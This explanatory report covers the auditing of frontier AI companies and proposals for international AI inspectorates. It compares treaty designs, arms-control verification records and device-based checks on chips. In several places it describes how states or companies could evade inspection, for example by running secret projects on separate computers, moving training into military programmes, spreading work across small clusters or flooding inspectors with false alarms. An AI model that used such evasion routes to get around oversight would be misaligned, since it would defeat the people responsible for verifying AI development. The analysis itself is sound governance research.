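"Employee-like access" is loose enough that another company could use it for something much more limited. The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* defines a more precise scale of four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. A first-level audit examines a particular system over a limited period and largely takes the company's information on trust. At higher levels, auditors see more, examine the company as a whole and rely less on its word. The fourth level requires continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors.

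The paper treats the first level as a starting point for frontier companies in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels would need further research. Only the fourth is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty, because a state that suspects its rival of cheating cannot assume the rival's companies are telling the truth.

METR's arrangement is hard to place on this scale. Its staff are present continuously and can question employees, which goes well beyond a brief test of one model. But they work on Anthropic's laptops, and Anthropic can keep some information from them. If Anthropic ran a secret project on separate computers, they might never find out. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic is doing this. The arrangement is a sensible way to examine a cooperative company, but a treaty would also have to cover companies and governments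 that did not cooperate.

The paper calls for audit teams with expertise in AI, security and auditing, which few individuals combine. To protect their independence, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. It also recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. METR already meets a stricter standard on payment than these rules require, but it has less protection against companies choosing their own evaluators, because Anthropic can invite whomever it likes.

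### State rules and the White House accord

Lawmakers in California and Illinois have drafted rules for auditors that would not depend on each company's goodwill. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. These organisations would have to show that they were qualified and independent of the industry, and could lose their approval if either stopped being true. A certified developer would gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by its models.

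That reward would give developers a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the organisation with the easiest standards. A state official who can withdraw an organisation's approval offers some protection against this, but only if the official's staff can tell a weak certificate from a strong one.

California's AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, deals with auditors' conduct. Anyone carrying out an AI audit required by state law would have to register with the state, and the public could report misconduct. Auditors could not take a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The bill would not itself require audits, so it would matter only if other laws did. Illinois's SB 315 does provide for outside audits of large frontier developers.

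The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and much looser. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and according to Anthropic they pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company can meet that pledge with an evaluator it chooses and pays, on terms it negotiates in private, and can later replace that evaluator.

The accord did bring in six of the most important American companies at once, whereas a state law may take years to pass and can face a challenge in court. Anthropic cited its pledge when it announced the arrangement with METR, but Amodei had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing. The accord may therefore have done more to hold Anthropic to an existing plan than to change its mind.

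Congress could also override state AI laws. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, would have displaced a good deal of them, according to thezvi. One national standard would be simpler for auditors and companies than a different one in each state. But if Congress displaced the states' rules for auditors without writing its own, evaluators would be left with whatever terms they could negotiate.

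## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

Everyone who inspects an AI company today does so with the company's permission or on behalf of a single government or bloc. Researchers have proposed several international bodies with wider authority. Their proposals often specify precisely what the body would check, but several leave open who its inspectors would be or who would pay them.

The United States and China are the two countries an international AI inspectorate would most need to inspect. By late November 2026 they had set up a dialogue on AI, promised a channel for reporting incidents and announced unspecified "joint guardrails", but they had not agreed to any inspections.

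### An agency with a good reputation

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined an International AI Agency for a time when a company was close to building AI powerful enough to transform society. The agency would track the most advanced projects, encourage good safety practices, and censure or try to shut down dangerous projects. He left open whether it would be a treaty organisation or a private nonprofit, which could monitor companies only with their consent.

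The agency would rely mainly on informal legitimacy. Karnofsky supposed that it had already attracted the best people, and that governments usually followed its recommendations because the recommendations were well informed and well argued. It would not have to follow fixed rules for responding to each kind of violation, which would help in a field that changes quickly, but governments could ignore recommendations they disliked.

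Karnofsky was working out what such an agency should do, so he did not explain how it would recruit or pay staff. He also assumed, for simplicity, that the agency and the AI company were both trying to do good and trusted each other, though he acknowledged that real relations could be worse. This assumption is important because, in an emergency, the agency might urge governments to suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. Governments would want to know where the people giving that advice had worked and who was paying them.

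### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would examine whether each country's laws and regulators met an international standard, and certify the countries that passed. By default, it would not inspect companies, leaving them to national regulators. One of the models for the plan was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well countries supervise aviation instead of checking every airline.

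Countries would enforce the standard through trade. If a country failed to meet it, the others would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included its AI, and could stop selling it AI chips. The organisation could also refuse to certify any country that had not written these bans into its own law. With the bans already in law, punishing a violator would not depend on governments acting together, as it usually does. They would have to act together to avoid it.

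The design makes inspection easier to accept because no foreign official has to enter an AI company. The organisation's examiners would mostly judge regulators, so they would need legal and administrative skill as well as technical knowledge. The national regulators would still need AI engineers, whom the British, American and European testing bodies already struggle to find. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies directly for countries that lack the capacity, so it would need some engineers of its own.

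The drawback is that foreigners could learn about a rival's companies only through the rival's own regulator. An examiner could confirm that the American testing centre had staff and legal powers, but would find it hard to tell whether the White House had suppressed one of its findings. The plan also leaves out AI that a government builds for its military or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expect progress there to be slower. A government could therefore avoid the rules by moving a training run into a military programme.

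The threat of lost trade would probably work on a small country. It is less convincing against the United States, because a country that refused every product containing American AI would badly hurt its own economy.

### An agency built in five phases

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge prefers an agency that monitors companies and data centres directly. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how it could develop in five phases. National institutes first test the leading models, then share results and exchange staff. Next, governments agree on common standards at international summits. The agency then begins to monitor compliance, at first only by checking that companies have published what they promised. Inspectors visit data centres only in the last phase, on a trial basis.

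Belfield points out that the IAEA developed slowly, and that states settled on its model inspection agreement only about thirteen years after founding it. Slow growth would give AI inspectors time to learn and earn trust, but AI would change many times in thirteen years.

The agency would also help countries share in the benefits of AI, which would give those without large AI companies a reason to join. The main incentive Belfield proposes, though, is access to chips. Under a separate agreement, countries could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if they met the agency's standards. He thinks this could work because many steps in making these chips each depend on one to three companies, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods each have between six and 59 manufacturers.

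His account of the agency does not cover inspectors' pay or the budget. It implies that the first staff would come from the national institutes, which would do the early work. Those institutes have not developed as he hoped when he wrote in 2024. The American institute now has instructions to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation, which makes it a poor foundation for an international agency.

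Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of the general rivalry between the two countries, China's objections to American controls on chip exports, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Later events fit this prediction fairly well. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA (2026). They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but the declaration is about securing supplies, not inspecting one another. A Chinese spokesperson responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groups.

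An inspectorate of allies could agree more easily on whom to hire. But the United States would be opening its companies to inspection while its main competitor did not join, and it probably wouldn't accept that for long.

### A council of two

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes an executive council that would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could expand later. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, who would serve for four years and could serve a second term.

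The draft is unusually specific about funding and control. The council adopts the budget, which its members fund. Both countries must consent to any decision to act, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. One country alone could therefore block a budget or the renewal of the director-general's term, but it could not dismiss the director-general.

The council must also approve challenge inspections. If the mutual consent rule applies to them, the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory.

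For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the draft goes further than any arms-control treaty described so far. The country would have to give the technical body all the training code and data before the run began. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site, and the run could start only after both had approved it in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, but they could not take data or storage devices away.

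Chinese officials would read American companies' training code, and American officials would read Chinese companies' code. The approved list makes this less alarming, because the code should contain no secret new method. A company's data and engineering could still be worth copying, even from memory. Each inspector could also delay a competitor's harmless project by withholding a signature.

The technical body would pass what it learned about declared training runs to both governments, which would also carry out their own verification. Each government could rely on its own inspectors and spies, so neither would have to believe an international official, which removes much of the problem of acceptance. However, the two governments could reach opposite conclusions with nobody to decide between them, and other members would have to choose whom to believe.

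The article that creates the technical body lists seven divisions, from chip tracking to legal affairs, but sets no rules for hiring their staff. Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes. Nationality, pay and later jobs are hard to treat as details, because inspectors who check training code for unapproved methods must be skilled enough to have written the code themselves.

| Design | What it would check | Who would do the checking | What would back it up |
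|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's agency (2022) | The most advanced AI projects | The best available people, with no method of hiring given | Its reputation, and governments that take its advice |
| International AI Organization (2023) | Countries' laws and regulators | International examiners, with national regulators checking companies | Trade bans |
| International AI Agency (2024) | Companies and data centres | National institutes at first, then the agency | Access to advanced chips |
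| US–Chinese coalition (2025) | Chips, training runs and research | A technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, and stronger measures if these fail |

### Counting how states have inspected one another

Scher and colleagues' plan to have Americans and Chinese check each other follows the usual practice between two countries. Two teams studied this practice in April 2026 at a two-day event for arms-control researchers. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which lists 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance with arms-control agreements made between 1959 and 2015.

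Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-country agreements. Their percentages for the other 38 mechanisms imply the following numbers.

| | Two-country agreements | Agreements among more countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party-on-party inspection | 58 | 20 | 78 |
| Institutional inspection | 3 | 18 | 21 |
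| Total | 61 | 38 | 99 |

The best-known example of countries directly inspecting each other comes from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

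Party-on-party inspection becomes unwieldy as membership grows. If every member inspects every other, *n* members need *n*(*n* − 1) inspection arrangements. Two countries would need only two, but the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 37,056, so it made sense for them to create one body of inspectors.

Institutions also have a larger role when one country suspects another. According to Chennery and colleagues, they carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database but account for only 21% of all mechanisms. If each challenge verification is a separate mechanism, challenge verifications make up 43% of the institutional mechanisms (9 of 21) and 5% of the party-on-party ones (4 of 78).

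These counts describe what negotiators wrote down, and don't show how often inspectors used each mechanism or whether they caught violations. A mechanism counts once even if inspectors have never used it. For example, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

The 61 two-country mechanisms were also not chosen independently. One treaty can contain several, and Washington and Moscow negotiated some of the most detailed treaties with each other, often by adapting the previous one. If American and Soviet officials had preferred a neutral inspectorate in the 1970s, the 95% figure might be very different, so it is weak evidence about what Washington and Beijing would choose.

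The database also leaves out agreements that governments never reached because they could not settle how to inspect. If governments tend to give up when the only workable method is an international inspectorate, the agreements in the database will make such inspectorates look less necessary than they are.

### Why the two teams disagree about the first step

Both teams used the same 99 mechanisms but recommend different first steps. (One analysis includes 31 agreements and the other 33.) Chennery and colleagues would begin with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that a treaty among many countries needs its own inspectorate from the start, modelled mainly on the OPCW.

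The two teams disagree mostly because they asked different questions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues assume a multilateral treaty and ask what inspectors it would need, leaving aside whether the United States and China would sign it. Chennery and colleagues ask what governments could do soon. A minister who thinks a treaty is ten years away could reasonably follow both.

The data support Chennery and colleagues' first step, "government-to-lab" oversight, less than they seem to. Under the two-country missile treaty, each government could inspect the other, and this mutual exposure kept both interested in the inspections. Government-to-lab oversight lacks it because a company cannot inspect the government in return. The evidence from bank supervision and from evaluators inside AI companies is therefore more relevant.

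Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an international network should continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities and visit other sites when something looked wrong. An unexplained burst of computing could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state would have to accuse another.

Automatic triggers would spare smaller countries from confronting a great power, but they need to be accurate. Suppose the network checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly raised an alarm at 1% of them. Inspectors would face ten false alarms a month. A body of 100 inspectors, working in teams of five that each needed two weeks per visit, could make about 40 visits a month. If the error rate rose to 5%, the inspectors would face 50 false alarms a month and fall behind. A country with something to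 hide could also set off alarms on purpose to keep inspectors busy elsewhere.

### What devices can do in place of people

Monitoring devices would reduce the number of things inspectors have to vouch for. Institutions already use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

Inspectors can check roughly where a chip is without trusting its owner's account. An inspector's computer sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 km away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The inspectors do have to trust that nobody has copied the chip's secret key.

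War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes, as a further step, chips that use cryptography to prove how they were used without revealing the training method. A company could then show it had stayed within a limit while keeping its trade secrets.

People would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips, but random sampling would make this manageable. If someone has altered 1% of the chips in a large data centre, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Both countries can watch the draw, so neither has to trust the other's choice of chips.

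Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors have to find undeclared chips before they can check them remotely, because an owner can decline to install the software that remote checks require. Finding the chips depends on sales records, satellite images, electricity use and informants.

Small clusters are another difficulty. At full speed, the 16 H100 chips that the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take two years to reach the draft's ban at 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²², where runs begin to need approval. Better methods would make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, five or six chips could do next year what 16 do now, and after three years a single chip would be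 enough.

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods. Sensors cannot detect ideas, so verifying compliance with this restriction would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Devices can do much of the counting, but an agreement that relied on counting alone would become weaker every year.

Using devices also shifts some of the trust from inspectors to the people who design the devices. That can be an improvement, because American and Chinese engineers could take apart the same design and test it for months, while nobody can test an inspector's loyalties that thoroughly. But the engineers would have to do this work together, or at least each side would have to accept the other's right to do it.

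In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad aims for AI into specific claims that someone can check, and how the United States and China could develop verification methods that both trust. The team, which includes researchers from both countries, published the paper on 24 November, five days after the two presidents met. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treat the three as complementary, so a mathematical proof would not make oversight unnecessary. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

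The paper is useful partly because some of its co-authors are Chinese. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but they can say which ideas would have no chance in China. Many proposals come from an overlapping group of mostly Western researchers, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never worked together. Trager and Harack, who designed the certification plan, also worked with Scher on a later Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), whose contributors included specialists in nuclear non-proliferation. Two of Trager's other co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, helped to write the paper with the Chinese researchers.

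### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official dialogue came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

A White House fact sheet confirmed in September, when Xi Jinping visited, that the United States and China had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would set up a channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The channel is meant to stop an AI accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. It was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA, and officials were still relying on direct contact between senior people.

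Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

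TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. Inspecting compliance would be extremely hard. The governments would first have to define a "major" action and decide whether an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. The best evidence would be in military command records, which each country would be very reluctant to show the other.

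On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

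The dialogue could still help prepare for inspectors. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had recommended much the same in July in a proposal called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would use what it learned from the other to improve its own safety work, and experts would discuss the less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings.

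Exchanging testing methods requires little trust, because each side can try the other's methods and see whether they work. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods, they would at least have those in common when they later disagreed about a result. The exchanges would also let each government meet the other's specialists, and it might one day have to choose acceptable inspectors from among them.

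### Would a great power let inspectors in?

The obvious objection to all these plans is that neither the United States nor China will admit foreign inspectors. After the September summit, Trump said of AI, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He was rejecting closer cooperation in general rather than a particular inspection plan, but his reasoning also applies to inspections, because the country that is ahead has more secrets to lose.

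The 1963 negotiations between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests are a discouraging precedent. Underground tests were the hardest to detect from outside, and the two sides could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. According to War on the Rocks, the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which continued for decades.

An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. Governments might limit training in huge data centres, which satellites and power records can reveal, and leave smaller projects alone because checking them would require inspectors on site. That would be better than no agreement, but developers would have a reason to move their riskiest work to smaller projects.

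The missile inspections at Votkinsk are the best evidence that a reluctant state can accept foreign inspectors. The Soviet Union had resisted them for decades before it let thirty Americans live outside one of its missile factories. In return, it gained the same right in Utah. Each government could send people it trusted, and the inspectors only needed to know what was leaving the factory, not how to build the missiles.

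The missile precedent supports joint inspection of chips more strongly than joint inspection of AI models. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could check the chips that come in and go out, but a finished model can be sent out over a network. To learn what a company had trained, they would have to look inside, and the company would then have much better reason to fear losing secrets.

Governments can also choose a design that exposes less to foreign inspectors. Trager and colleagues' plan would keep inspectors from other countries out of AI companies. Belfield would limit them to checking the largest data centres for tampering.

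In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and eight weeks later he announced guardrails with China. He has not offered to admit inspectors, and promising unspecified rules commits him to little, but his shift is a reason not to treat either government's current position as permanent.

### Would a larger membership weaken inspections?

Some critics fear that a body open to every country would give most of them a vote and a complaints procedure but little power to inspect the major AI developers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this fear, because it has 191 parties but requires full inspections only in those without nuclear weapons. Inspectors under an AI treaty could likewise end up checking university computers in Brazil more thoroughly than the largest data centres in Texas.

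In the Uppsala data, Chennery and colleagues found that inspectors from institutions tend to have access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other look more closely at particular items, such as individual missiles. An AI agreement would need both kinds of access, since inspectors have to search for undeclared data centres and examine the chips in declared ones.

Voting rules may matter more than the number of members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and gives its inspectors stronger rights on paper than many smaller agreements do, even against great powers. One alternative draft of an AI treaty would let a 15-member council approve a challenge inspection by majority vote, so eight countries could send inspectors to the United States or China. In the two-member council, one objection might stop them.

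A powerful country might refuse to join a body in which eight others could vote to inspect it. Nor would a vote guarantee access. If guards at a Chinese or American data centre turned inspectors away, the other members would have proof of obstruction but not of a violation.

An agreement between only two countries has a gap, because AI companies can rent chips abroad. On 16 November the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. American and Chinese inspectors could not enter a data centre in a third country without that country's permission.

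Trager and colleagues think a small group of countries might have to start the regime and admit others later. Scher and colleagues likewise would begin with the United States and China and hope to include as many countries as possible. Starting small makes the first agreement easier, but countries that join later have to accept rules they did not write. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unfair, and it later built nuclear weapons outside the treaty.
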